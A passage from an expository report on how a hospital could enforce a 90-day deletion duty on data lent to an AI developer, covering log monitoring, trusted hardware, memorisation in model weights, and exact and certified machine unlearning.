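If A audits only a sample of loans, compliance depends on deterrence. For example, if A audits one loan in ten, a consumer that cared only about money would delete the data only if the penalty were more than ten times what it could gain by keeping it.

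Here the hospital is A and the developer is B. The developer accepts the terms before it receives the scans. When the 90 days are up, the hospital sends an auditor, who might search the developer's disks, check its backups and read its deletion logs. A1 is already a strong assumption, because Hilty and colleagues define deletion as keeping no copies of the data's value. An auditor can prove a copy exists by finding one, but can hardly rule out a copy on a drive in somebody's desk.

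After training, assumption A1 may not hold. The three requirements can still be met, since a developer can agree to an audit of its model and the hospital can order one and act on the result. But if "deleted" also covers the scans' influence on the weights, the auditor needs a reliable test of whether that influence has been removed, and the formula assumes such a test exists.

A1 also protects only the hospital. It guarantees that the auditor will catch a developer that kept the data, but it does not prevent the auditor from accusing a developer that deleted everything, which P3 would then penalise. This matters little for files, because an auditor who reports a surviving scan can produce it as evidence. A statistical test of a model may not provide such concrete evidence, so a fair contract would need a second assumption that limits false accusations.

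### Monitoring deletion in working systems

Software can do part of the auditor's work by checking logs. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that compares a log of dated events with a policy and reports every violation. The policy language is metric first-order temporal logic, which can express time limits as well as relations between particular people, systems and items of data. The hospital's rule would look roughly like this:

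receive(scan) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,89d] delete(scan)

The formula applies to each scan separately, so the report would identify any scan the developer had missed. MonPoly gives its verdict only after reading the events it needs. For a missing deletion, this means waiting until the deadline has passed, so MonPoly detects late deletions but does not prevent them.

Nokia's data-collection campaign, which gathered participants' locations and information about their calls and text messages, provided an early test. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, describes how researchers audited the logs against rules on sharing, anonymisation and deletion. One rule required that data be deleted from all the appropriate systems when deletion was requested, which is close to what the hospital wants from a developer with several servers.

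The logs came from several components, and their time stamps did not always show which event came first. If one server records a copy and another records a deletion in the same second, the order determines whether a copy survives. The researchers avoided the problem by writing the policies in a restricted form that MonPoly can check correctly after merging all events with the same time stamp. *Monitoring Usage-Control Policies in Distributed Systems* (Basin, Harvan and colleagues, 2011) also treats the order of simultaneous events as the main difficulty, in an application that produced millions of log entries a day.

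The volume of data is not a serious obstacle. A later study at Google checked rules about access to sensitive resources in two years of logs from about 35,000 computers. The logs contained 26 billion events and took up 0.4 terabytes, and 1,000 machines processed them in 2 to 12 hours. According to Basin and colleagues, this was 100 times as many events and 50 times as much data as in the Nokia study, so Nokia's logs contained roughly 260 million events and took up 8 gigabytes. A loan of 10,000 scans would produce far less log data.

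The log's contents are a bigger problem. In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois used MonPoly to check an industrial log against parts of the EU's data protection law and found violations. They first had to transform the log, because events such as "process data" seldom appear in logs under those names. They also conclude that software cannot entirely replace human auditors. For example, it can check that an organisation sent a required notice, but it generally cannot check whether the notice contained the right information.

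A deletion entry has a similar weakness. In Arfelt and colleagues' scheme, the organisation holding the data logs its own "delete" actions. That suits an organisation that wants to find its own mistakes. In the hospital's case, the developer would be writing the log used to decide whether it pays a penalty. Copies of the data could remain even if the developer had recorded a deletion.

More recent systems connect MonPoly or similar tools to running software to prevent violations. One rule in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* requires consent before each use of personal data. A monitor can enforce this rule if the software requests its approval before each use. *Maris* (2025) applies the same approach to groups of cooperating AI agents. MonPoly checks whether an action satisfies the policies, and a violation triggers a preset response. Both examples suit a ban on using the scans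 after day 90 better than a duty to delete them, because the monitor checks attempted actions, and a developer can keep the scans without attempting any.

Taint, Track, and Control, a framework that Basin and colleagues describe in their retrospective, also covers data derived from the original. It records which users' data affected each value in an application's memory and storage. Before the application reveals a value, MonPoly checks that history against the users' policies. Such a record could help the developer find the scans and the reports and tables computed from them. But the application has to run inside the framework from the start, so a hospital could not add this tracking after the loan had ended.

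### Trusted hardware on the consumer's side

Trusted hardware is one way to run the Eraser on the developer's machine. Pretschner and colleagues expected it to supply the secure store and reliable information about the consumer's mechanisms. The information would come from attestation, a hardware-signed record of which program is running.

In a typical arrangement, the hospital sends encrypted scans. A chip in the developer's machine computes a fingerprint of the monitoring program as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that the developer cannot extract. The hospital sends the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of the version it approved. At the deadline, the monitoring program destroys the decryption key. Any encrypted copies become unreadable, including those in backups, so nobody has to find and erase each one.

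This would make several of the Eraser's assumptions more realistic. The hospital would no longer have to trust the developer about which program is running, and tampering would be harder to hide. *A Trustworthy Usage Control Enforcement Framework* describes usage control software that can detect interference with its own infrastructure. Training on many machines complicates the arrangement because the monitors have to coordinate. In *A Fully Decentralized Data Usage Control Enforcement Infrastructure*, Kelbert and Pretschner point out that a central monitor would be a single point of failure and propose distributing the enforcement.

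Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is correct. If the approved monitor overlooks a temporary file that contains decrypted scans, the hardware will still attest to the monitor. The hospital must also approve the training program, whose purpose is to read the decrypted scans and write out a set of weights. Destroying the key on day 90 makes the stored scans unreadable, but the developer can still run the model.

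## What would have to be deleted once a model has been trained on the data?

If the model's weights still hold the hospital's scans in some form, the duty to delete arguably covers the weights too. Usage control has a formal way to record where data is held, and it works well for copies of a file. For a trained model, someone must first choose a rule for what data passes into the weights during training, and the two simplest rules lead to bad results.

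### Data and containers

A rule such as "delete scan0001.png after 90 days" names one file, so it does not cover a copy under another name or the same picture in an image viewer's memory. *Representation-Independent Data Usage Control* (Pretschner, Lovat and Büchler, 2011) therefore separates data from containers. A container is any concrete thing that can hold data, such as a file, a memory region, a window on a screen or a network packet. One data item, such as a patient's scan, can be in many containers at once.

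Their monitor keeps a data state, a record of which data items are in which containers at a given moment. Its main part is a storage function:

storage: Container → P(Data)

The storage function gives the set of data items in each container. Two other mappings record which containers change together and what each one is called, so that a file's contents can still be tracked after it is renamed. A transition function updates the record after every event. If the developer copies file f to a new file g, storage(g) becomes equal to storage(f). If the developer then deletes f, storage(f) becomes empty, but storage(g) stays the same.

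A policy can refer to this record directly. The formula isOnlyIn(d, C) means that no container outside the set C holds data item d. Pretschner and his co-authors write "data d has been deleted" as isOnlyIn(d, ∅), because if the set of permitted containers is empty, no container may hold d. With one step per day from 1 January, the hospital's rule for each scan d becomes:

after(90, always(isOnlyIn(d, ∅)))

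Step 90 is 1 April, and the data state at that step reflects every event up to 31 March, the last day of the loan. A requirement on this state is stronger than a rule that only requires a "delete" event, because a developer who deletes one copy and keeps another still violates the state requirement.

A prototype for the OpenBSD operating system enforced a rule of this kind by letting a user play a song only within 30 seconds of first opening it. The researchers copied the song to a second file, renamed the copy and wrote its contents into a third file. When they tried to play the third file after the 30 seconds, the system played an error message instead, because its tracker had recorded that the file contained the song.

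### Training as a flow of data

Pretschner, Lovat and Büchler wrote about songs, pictures and web pages, and did not consider machine learning. Applying their definitions to training is therefore an extension of their model and not one of their results. In the operating-system version, a running program is itself a container, so training on the hospital's scans would look like this:

1. The training program opens the files. The tracker records that the program now holds all 10,000 scans.
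2. The program computes gradients and adjusts the weights in its own memory. The tracker sees none of this, because it only observes the program's requests to the operating system.
3. The program writes the weights to a file. The tracker assumes that anything in the program may have gone into the file, so storage(weights) now contains all 10,000 scans.

On this record, erasing the image files does not satisfy isOnlyIn(d, ∅) for any scan. The developer can comply only by destroying the model.

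The same rule covers much more than the model. Pretschner and colleagues acknowledge that their tracker suffers from "label creep", meaning that if a program reads a file with even one sensitive bit in it, the tracker marks everything the program writes afterwards as sensitive. A log file with the words "training finished" would count as holding 10,000 scans. If a clinic then used the model to write a report on a new patient, the report would also count as holding the scans, and the hospital's rule, taken literally, would require the clinic to delete it on day 90.

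The opposite rule is that training passes no data into the weights. The usage control model gives this rule some support, because it tracks data from container to container and is not meant to detect every dependency. No part of the weights file is a copy of a scan's pixels. Under this rule, storage(weights) stays empty, so the developer meets the duty by deleting the image files and can keep the trained model.

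Unlearning would need a rule of its own, which removes a scan from the record for the weights:

after unlearn(weights, d): storage(weights) := storage(weights) \ {d}

The framework allows any transition function, so this rule is easy to add. But the tracker would then remove the scan from its records whenever an event called "unlearn" occurred, whatever the program had done to the weights. With file deletion, an engineer can justify the equivalent rule by explaining how the file system works. The unlearning procedure would need a similar justification, which the tracker cannot provide.

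*Achieving Accountability with Distributed Data Usage Control Technology* (Pretschner, 2014) notes that a policy can include a declassification rule, which lifts a restriction once the data has become less sensitive. In its example, the original policy stops applying when someone aggregates a data item with more than 1,000 others. Training combines each scan with 9,999 others, so this rule would exempt the model from the policy as soon as training finished. The rule makes sense for an average over 1,000 patients, which reveals little about any one of them, but for a model it makes sense only if the model also retains almost no information about any one scan.

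### How much training data do the weights hold?

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which learn from text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much such models can store by training small ones on random sequences. These sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. The researchers measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the model to encode each sequence. As they added more sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

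*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got a different figure, about 0.8 bits per weight. Both figures describe what training achieved, not proven limits on what weights can hold.

As a rough calculation for the hospital, suppose each scan is half a megabyte, so all 10,000 take up about 5 gigabytes, and the diagnostic model has 25 million weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store 90 million bits, or about 11 megabytes. That is around 0.2% of the scans' total size, too little to hold every scan pixel by pixel. It still averages 9,000 bits per scan, and 33 bits are enough to single out one person among everybody alive. The model could also use its capacity unevenly and store around 20 scans in full. The 3.6-bit figure comes from language models and may be quite different for a network that processes images.

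Real training is uneven in this way. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

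About 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a collection of nearly 200,000 books passed the test for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but the model had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages with at least a 1% chance of extraction covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*. In a further experiment, the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book when given its opening words.

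These results rule out the assumption that weights never hold training data. They are also evidence against declassification by number of items, since the model stored *1984* even though it was one of a vast number of texts in the training data. The test found little or nothing for most books, but the weights may still hold some of their text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns what is in the weights, from extraction, which concerns what comes out. Some memorised text never comes out in ordinary use. Further training can bring it out, as when researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to recover pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

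### When does a match count as evidence?

A developer could also face a false accusation. Cooper's note criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper that reports recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned models. That percentage counts matches as short as five words, while researchers normally require about 50 tokens, or 37 words. The paper pools matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and each prompt includes a detailed summary of the excerpt that can give away some of its wording. It also has no control experiment on books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, but concludes that the headline percentages are based on an invalid measurement. People preparing copyright lawsuits had already asked him about using the paper as evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which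 formally defines when a match is valid evidence of extraction, was also written with courts in mind.

Cooper and Lemley's team did run such controls. They tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained, and found no extractable passages apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It still reproduced four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including passages the book quotes from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources. A hospital that found one of its scans in a model's output would likewise have to rule out that the model had learned it from another source, such as a textbook.

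Models memorise training data much better when it is repeated. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of language models, each a randomly chosen number of times between 0 and 256. How well a model memorised an item depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the training set. A password that appeared once was memorised better in a smaller set than in a larger one. Models could also lose material that was inserted early in training and not repeated later. If image models behave similarly, the hospital has reason to worry, because the developer goes through a fairly small set of scans 50 times, right up to the end of training.

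Weak traces are harder to interpret. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) examines a test that compares a sentence from the training data with a version in which one word differs. The models gave the original a higher probability in 92–100% of pairs, but this can happen without memorisation. A good writer's word is often the more natural choice, so a model that predicts English well would give it a higher probability even without having seen the sentence. The test began to measure something other than word choice only when the training data contained more than roughly a thousand copies of the sentence. Similarly, a diagnostic model might do well on a hospital scan because it has memorised the scan or because the tumour is typical.

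### Tracking amounts of data

Since the true answer lies between "everything" and "nothing", a tracker that records amounts might seem better suited to a model. Lovat, Oudinet and Pretschner built one for ordinary files in *On Quantitative Dynamic Data Flow Tracking* (2014). It calculates an upper bound on how many different units of a data item, such as bytes or database records, each container could hold. Suppose a file holds 10 units and a program copies 6 of them to a second file, then copies 6 again. Simple addition gives 12, but the second file can't hold more than 10 different units. To avoid counting units twice, the tracker keeps a graph of all earlier transfers and computes the largest amount that could have flowed through it from the source to each container. Lovat and colleagues prove that the bound is never below the amount present.

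With this tracker, a policy can set a limit instead of demanding complete absence:

after(90, always(atMostInSet(scans, q, {weights})))

From step 90 onwards, the weights could then hold at most q units of the scans. Lovat and colleagues had cases like this in mind, such as a rule that nobody may email a file containing more than one megabyte of confidential data.

The bounds give very little information when applied to training. With 32 bits for each of 25 million weights, the weights file takes up 100 megabytes. The program read about 5 gigabytes of scans to produce it, so the bound is 100 megabytes, the size of the file itself. The result is worse if the hospital tracks each scan separately. Each of the 10,000 scans is only half a megabyte, so the tracker would record that the weights might hold all of it, even though they can't hold all the scans at once.

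The developer could also lower the bound without removing anything. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 would cut the bound to 25 megabytes, and the model would probably behave much as before. File size is also a poor guide to how much the weights store. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits, the measured capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

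Measuring size more accurately would not solve the problem, because the amount of data copied does not measure its influence. In the one-weight model from earlier, if the weight is 1.75 and the next scan's correct value is also 1.75, the gradient is zero and the weight does not change. The program has read the whole scan, but the scan has had no influence. Conversely, a developer might train ten models on other hospitals' data and use the borrowed scans only to pick the best one. No byte of the scans enters the chosen weights, but the scans determined which weights the developer kept. Lovat and colleagues' tracker ignores such indirect flows. It also assumes that no program compresses the data and that every unit is equally informative, and training breaks both assumptions. Lovat and colleagues use a group photograph to show that units can differ in how informative they are. Removing every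 other pixel and keeping only the bottom half both cut the data by 50%, but they have very different effects on how easily someone can recognise the people.

### Three readings of the duty

"Delete" was ambiguous even before machine learning. Kumari (2015), in *Model-Based Policy Derivation for Usage Control*, argues that no single definition is correct and that a technical expert should define the term for each field of use. For a trained model, that expert would have to choose between three readings:

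| Reading | What the developer does by day 90 | How a policy could express it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the copies | Erases the image files, caches and backups | isOnlyIn(d, M), where M contains the weights and the model's outputs | The weights may still hold some scans |
| Delete the model | Erases the copies and destroys the weights | isOnlyIn(d, ∅), with a tracker that passes every scan into the weights | Destroys general medical knowledge as well |
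| Remove the influence | Erases the copies and changes the weights to what they would have been without the scans | No formula about a single data state | Requires a comparison with training that never took place |

A monitor can enforce "delete the copies" and "delete the model" with existing methods, because both apply to files it can find. The extraction results show the risk to the hospital of having only the copies deleted. If the model has stored a scan as thoroughly as Llama stored *1984*, erasing the image file achieves little. Deleting the model removes that risk but also discards everything else the developer trained it to do. Courts would have to decide separately whether the weights legally count as a copy.

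UK Biobank's condition, that nobody can extract participant-level data from the model, falls between the first two readings. It is weaker than requiring the data's influence to be removed, because data can influence a model without being extractable. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, an attacker could tell with high accuracy (a score of 0.97 out of 1) which texts a model had trained on, even though the researchers could not extract any of them. Conversely, Phi 4 reproduced passages from a book it had not trained on. Testing what a model can output is therefore not enough to determine whether particular records influenced it.

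### Why one run cannot settle it

The record of a single run isn't enough to check that a model is "as if the data had never been used", or that a program doesn't leak secrets. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gives a general account of such rules. An ordinary property, such as "no training after day 90", holds or fails for each run of a program separately, whereas a hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs a program could produce. Secrecy, for example, requires the program's public output to be the same in any two runs that differ only in the secret.

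Removing the influence has the same form. If training involved no chance, the requirement would be:

For any two runs r and r′ with the same retain set: model(r, day 90) = model(r′, day 90)

The two runs may differ in the hospital's scans, and one may have none. In that run the developer ends with the retrained reference model, so every other run must end with it too.

The one-weight model shows why a record of one run is not enough. Scan A has the correct value 1 and scan B has the correct value 3. Training on both gives a weight of 1.75, and training on B alone gives 1.5. If the developer's unlearning program subtracts 0.25, the weight becomes exactly 1.5, and an auditor who compared it with the reference would find no difference.

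But suppose the program always subtracts 0.25, whatever scan A contains. If A's correct value had been 2, training would have moved the weight from 0 to 1 and then to 2, and unlearning would have left it at 1.75. Anyone who knew B and the program could work out A's value from the final weight. The program gave the right result for one value of A by luck, and no one could tell from the log of that run whether it works for every value.

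Two runs can prove a violation, as the weights of 1.5 and 1.75 do here, but not compliance, because some other value of A might still make a difference. Real training involves chance, so the comparison also takes many runs of each kind. Even one comparison requires the developer to train a model without the hospital's scans. The developer could then keep that model and discard the old one, which makes unlearning unnecessary.

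### Erasure by analysing the program

Researchers in programming languages have dealt with a similar demand by examining the program instead of its runs. In *Language-Based Information Erasure*, Chong and Myers (2005) give each piece of data a label that specifies who may learn about it now, a condition, and who may learn about it once the condition is true. For example, a shop's software may use a customer's card number until the payment is complete, and afterwards nothing the software does may depend on the number. The hospital's label would allow the developer to use a scan until day 90, after which only the hospital may learn from it.

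Hunt and Sands (2008), in *Just Forget It*, developed a way to check such a requirement before the program runs. Their analysis tracks, line by line, which variables could depend on the sensitive value. A variable becomes sensitive when a line calculates it from that value, and stops being sensitive when a later line overwrites it with something unrelated. A variable can also become sensitive through an indirect flow, where the program tests the sensitive value to decide what to put in the variable. At the point of erasure, no variable that remains accessible may still be sensitive. A program that passes the check satisfies the requirement in every possible run.

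The same reasoning carries over to a training program that starts again without the scans:

```
w := train(start, hospital_scans + other_scans)
(the developer uses w until day 90)
hospital_scans := empty
w := train(start, other_scans)
```

After the first line, w depends on the hospital's scans. The last line replaces it with weights calculated only from other data, so the program passes. The developer could also restore a copy of the weights saved before the first hospital scan arrived. In both cases, an auditor can decide whether the program passes by reading it, without measuring anything in the weights.

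Unlearning programs have a harder time. A typical one ends with a line such as:

```
w := unlearn(w, hospital_scans)
```

The new weights depend on the old weights and on the scans, so the analysis rejects the program even if the unlearning works perfectly. Likewise, if a program sets x to a secret number and then subtracts that number from x, the result is always zero, but an analysis that only follows dependencies still marks x as sensitive. The analysis could accept an unlearning program only with a separate mathematical proof that the effects of the scans cancel out. The same proof is also needed to justify removing a scan from the weights' entry in the data state.

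The check covers only what the program does. If an engineer chose 50 passes through the data after seeing results on the hospital's scans, that choice would carry over into the retrained model, and the program would not show how the number was chosen. The hospital also needs to know that the developer ran the program the auditor read, which trusted hardware could help establish.

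## Can unlearning with a mathematical guarantee discharge the duty?

If a developer retrains its model without the hospital's scans, anyone can check the result by reading the training program. A faster procedure needs a proof that it removes the same influence. Researchers have such proofs for several kinds of unlearning, but they designed most of these methods for far smaller withdrawals than the hospital's 10,000 scans. For the arithmetic below, suppose the developer trained on 100,000 scans, 90,000 of them from elsewhere.

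### Retraining from scratch

By definition, retraining on the other 90,000 scans meets the standard for unlearning, for any network or loss function. With batches of 32 and 50 passes over the data, retraining takes about 140,000 steps, 90% as many as the original training run.

Most of the literature treats this cost as prohibitive, because people withdraw at unpredictable times and each withdrawal could require another run. The hospital's deadline is in the contract, so the developer can train a replacement during the loan and switch models on day 90. The developer then pays for one extra run, which may be tolerable for a diagnostic model of moderate size.

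A harder problem is that the developer may no longer have the retain set. Suppose 50,000 of the other scans came from a second hospital, whose loan ended on day 60. Its contract required the developer to delete the scans but allowed it to keep the trained model, much as UK Biobank does. If the developer retrains on day 90, it can use only the 40,000 scans it still holds, so it loses what it was entitled to keep from the second hospital. Each contract is reasonable on its own, but complying with one makes it harder to comply with the other. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) is one paper on this problem.

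### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain only part of a model. They call it SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", and it works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into S equal parts, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, before each new slice.
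4. To classify a new scan, it lets all the models vote.

To remove a scan's influence, the developer finds the one model trained on it, goes back to the last checkpoint before the slice containing it, and retrains from there without the scan. The other models need no retraining because their training data never included it. This is exact unlearning, because the result has the same distribution as if the developer had trained without the scan from the start.

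In the original experiments, 20 shards of 50 slices each made unlearning 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting from a network already trained on public images made this drop much smaller. Recent work still builds on SISA. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to remove a whole category from an image classifier.

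The savings disappear quickly as the number of deletions grows. A randomly placed deletion misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so K deletions all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With 20 shards, one deletion affects one shard, 10 deletions affect about 8, and 50 affect about 18.5. Bourtoule and colleagues found no benefit from sharding once the number of requests exceeded about three times the number of shards. The hospital's 10,000 scans would be spread over all 20 shards, about 500 in each, so the developer would have to retrain every model.

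The result is different if each provider's data has its own shards. With 5,000 scans per shard, the hospital's scans fill two shards. On day 90 the developer deletes the two models trained on them, along with their checkpoints, and the other 18 models keep voting. Nothing needs retraining, so it doesn't matter whether the second hospital's scans still exist. A monitor can also carry out this unlearning itself, because it only has to delete files it can identify by name.

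Bourtoule and colleagues tested a related idea, grouping records by how likely their owners were to request deletion. They assumed that the developer knew these probabilities precisely. Developers rarely know them for individuals, but can easily know when deletion is due if a contract sets the date. The grouping reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Separating records by hospital could lower accuracy more, since a model trained on one hospital's scans learns only about that hospital's equipment and patients. Bourtoule and colleagues also warn that grouping people who are likely to withdraw may make predictions less fair.

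Slices can also be used for loans that end on different dates. The developer can add the data with the latest deadline first and the data with the earliest last. Each time a loan ends, the developer restores the checkpoint from before that provider's slice and deletes everything saved since. The model can learn from several hospitals together this way, but it becomes less capable with each deadline.

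Both arrangements have to be in place before training starts. Any choice the developer based on the hospital's scans, such as how much each model's vote should count, also carries over, as it does with full retraining.

### What a certificate promises

Certified unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its weights. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, set out a definition that most later work follows. As before, D is all the training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure. The unlearning procedure is U. U is an (ε, δ) procedure if, for every set T of possible models:

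P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D \ F) ∈ T) + δ

P(A(D \ F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T) + δ

The inequalities limit how much more likely any outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining, and vice versa. The number ε sets the limit on the ratio of the two probabilities, and δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

For example, suppose an auditor has a test for traces of the scans, and the test wrongly flags 5% of models that never saw them. If δ is negligible, the definition limits how many unlearned models the test can flag:

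| ε | e^ε | Largest share of unlearned models the test can flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |

At ε = 1, even the best possible test of this kind would miss at least 86% of unlearned models. At ε = 3, the certificate does not rule out a test that detects nearly all of them, so it gives the hospital very little assurance.

The definition compares distributions of models because similar weights are not enough to hide whether a record was used. Guo and colleagues give the example of a model in which each training record affects only one weight, and that weight is exactly zero if the record was absent. An unlearning procedure that shrinks the weight to 0.001 almost matches the retrained model, yet anyone who sees that weight can tell the record was in the training data. Certified methods therefore add random noise to hide the remaining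 difference.

### A Newton step for simple models

Guo and colleagues' method applies to models with a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing a record moves that point, and the method estimates where it has gone. Let w* be the trained weights, Δ the removed record's share of the gradient at w*, and H the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The new weights are:

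w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

This is a Newton step, a standard technique for finding the bottom of a curve from its slope and curvature. In the earlier one-weight model, scans A and B have the correct values 1 and 3, so training until the total loss is as low as possible brings the weight to 2. Scan A's gradient there is 2 − 1 = 1, and the curvature of scan B's loss is 1, so the step moves the weight to 2 + 1/1 = 3, the same value that training on B alone would have produced.

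The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For logistic regression, a common method of sorting items into two groups, it leaves a small error. To hide it, the developer adds a random term of size σ to the loss during the original training. The certificate then has:

ε = c × r / σ, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

Here r is an upper limit on the remaining gradient, which would be zero if the step had landed exactly at the new lowest point. Guo and colleagues prove that when one of n records is deleted, r is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)) for logistic regression with inputs scaled to length 1 or less, where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. With n = 100,000, λ = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 0.0001, r is at most 0.1 and c is about 4.39, so ε is about 0.44, which is a useful guarantee.

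For a batch of m records, the limit becomes m²/(λ²(n − m)). With the hospital's 10,000 scans, r rises to about 11 million and ε to about 49 million. Removing the scans one at a time lowers ε to roughly 4,600, which is still too large to guarantee anything.

These are worst-case limits. Guo and colleagues also use the actual data to derive a limit that is several orders of magnitude lower. They tested it on a million photographs of scenes, using a network trained on public images to turn each photograph into a list of numbers and a linear model to classify the lists. At ε = 1, the linear model could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but preparing it for removals lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

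A removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining the linear model took 124 seconds. This saves a lot of time for a service with thousands of separate requests. The hospital makes one large request on a known date, so the developer would be giving up five points of accuracy to save about two minutes.

The most distinctive scans may also be the hardest to remove. In a test on handwritten digits, Guo and colleagues found that oddly shaped 3s and 8s influenced the model most and typical ones least. A scan of a rare tumour probably has a similarly large influence, and may be easier to trace to a patient. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) compared three approximate unlearning methods on six datasets. The trade-offs between speed, accuracy and thorough removal were much sharper for certain worst-case sets of deletions than for random ones, and all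 of one hospital's scans would not be a random set.

Later work has improved the approximation. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) considers models with about as many weights as training records. With p weights and a fixed number of removals, the error shrinks as p^(−0.5) after one Newton step and as p^(−1.5) after two. But the method still needs a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

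The hospital's policy has to allow the developer to run the Newton step before erasing the scans, because the step uses them to calculate Δ. The developer must also leave time for a full retraining, because Guo and colleagues' procedure requires one when the accumulated error exceeds the limit.

### Certificates for deep networks

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, removed the need for a convex loss. Their method continues training on the retain set alone and adds noise at every step. In its main version, it first shrinks the weights if their overall length exceeds a set limit, and then repeats:

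w(t+1) = w(t) − η × (clip(g(t)) + λ × w(t)) + noise

Here g(t) is the gradient on the retain set, and "clip" shortens it if it is too long. The term with λ pulls the weights towards zero. The initial limit ensures that a model trained with the hospital's scans and one trained without them start within a known distance of each other. Clipping then limits how far each step can push the two models apart, and after enough steps the noise hides which starting point the developer used. The developer can then train normally on the retain set to recover accuracy.

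The certificate compares the result with what the same noisy procedure would produce from a retrained model, rather than with the retrained model itself. It still holds if the noise destroys everything both models learned, so the hospital can rely on it, but it does not assure the developer that the model will be usable.

Koloskova and colleagues unlearned a random tenth of the training data, the same proportion as in the hospital's case, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network with 20,000 weights regained 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while retraining needed 18. The saving was smaller at 50% accuracy, which took 23 passes with unlearning and 30 with retraining. In a larger network, they kept the publicly trained layers fixed and unlearned only from new final layers. On a version of the task with 100 categories, this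 network reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

The hospital's model has 25 million weights. If each weight receives the same amount of noise, the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it would be about 35 times as long as in the 20,000-weight network. Clipping keeps the useful part of each step the same length. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) show the effect of this on a small image transformer, a more modern kind of network. The method cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it.

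Dolgova and Stich also argue that an unlearning procedure with the strictest kind of certificate can't be both accurate and much faster than retraining. Such a certificate covers every possible starting model, including one with random weights. If the procedure could turn the old model into an accurate new one in far fewer steps than retraining takes, the same steps would also produce a nearly equally accurate model from random weights. But that would be retraining, which by assumption takes longer. The argument applies to procedures whose number of steps is fixed regardless of the starting model, and it doesn't rule out certificates that assume more about training.

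Their own method makes such an assumption. It divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. It also replaces the worst-case starting distance with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. After removing one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, it reached 83.4% accuracy in less than a minute, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes.

However, the certificate holds only if the estimate is high enough. Dolgova and Stich obtained the estimate by training ten pairs of models. In each pair, they trained one model on the original data and the other on the same data with a comparable set of records replaced. A developer can reuse the estimate for many similar deletions. But to calibrate it on the hospital's own scans for a single deletion on day 90, the developer would have to train ten models without those scans, and could keep one of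 those models.

### Differential privacy as a limit set in advance

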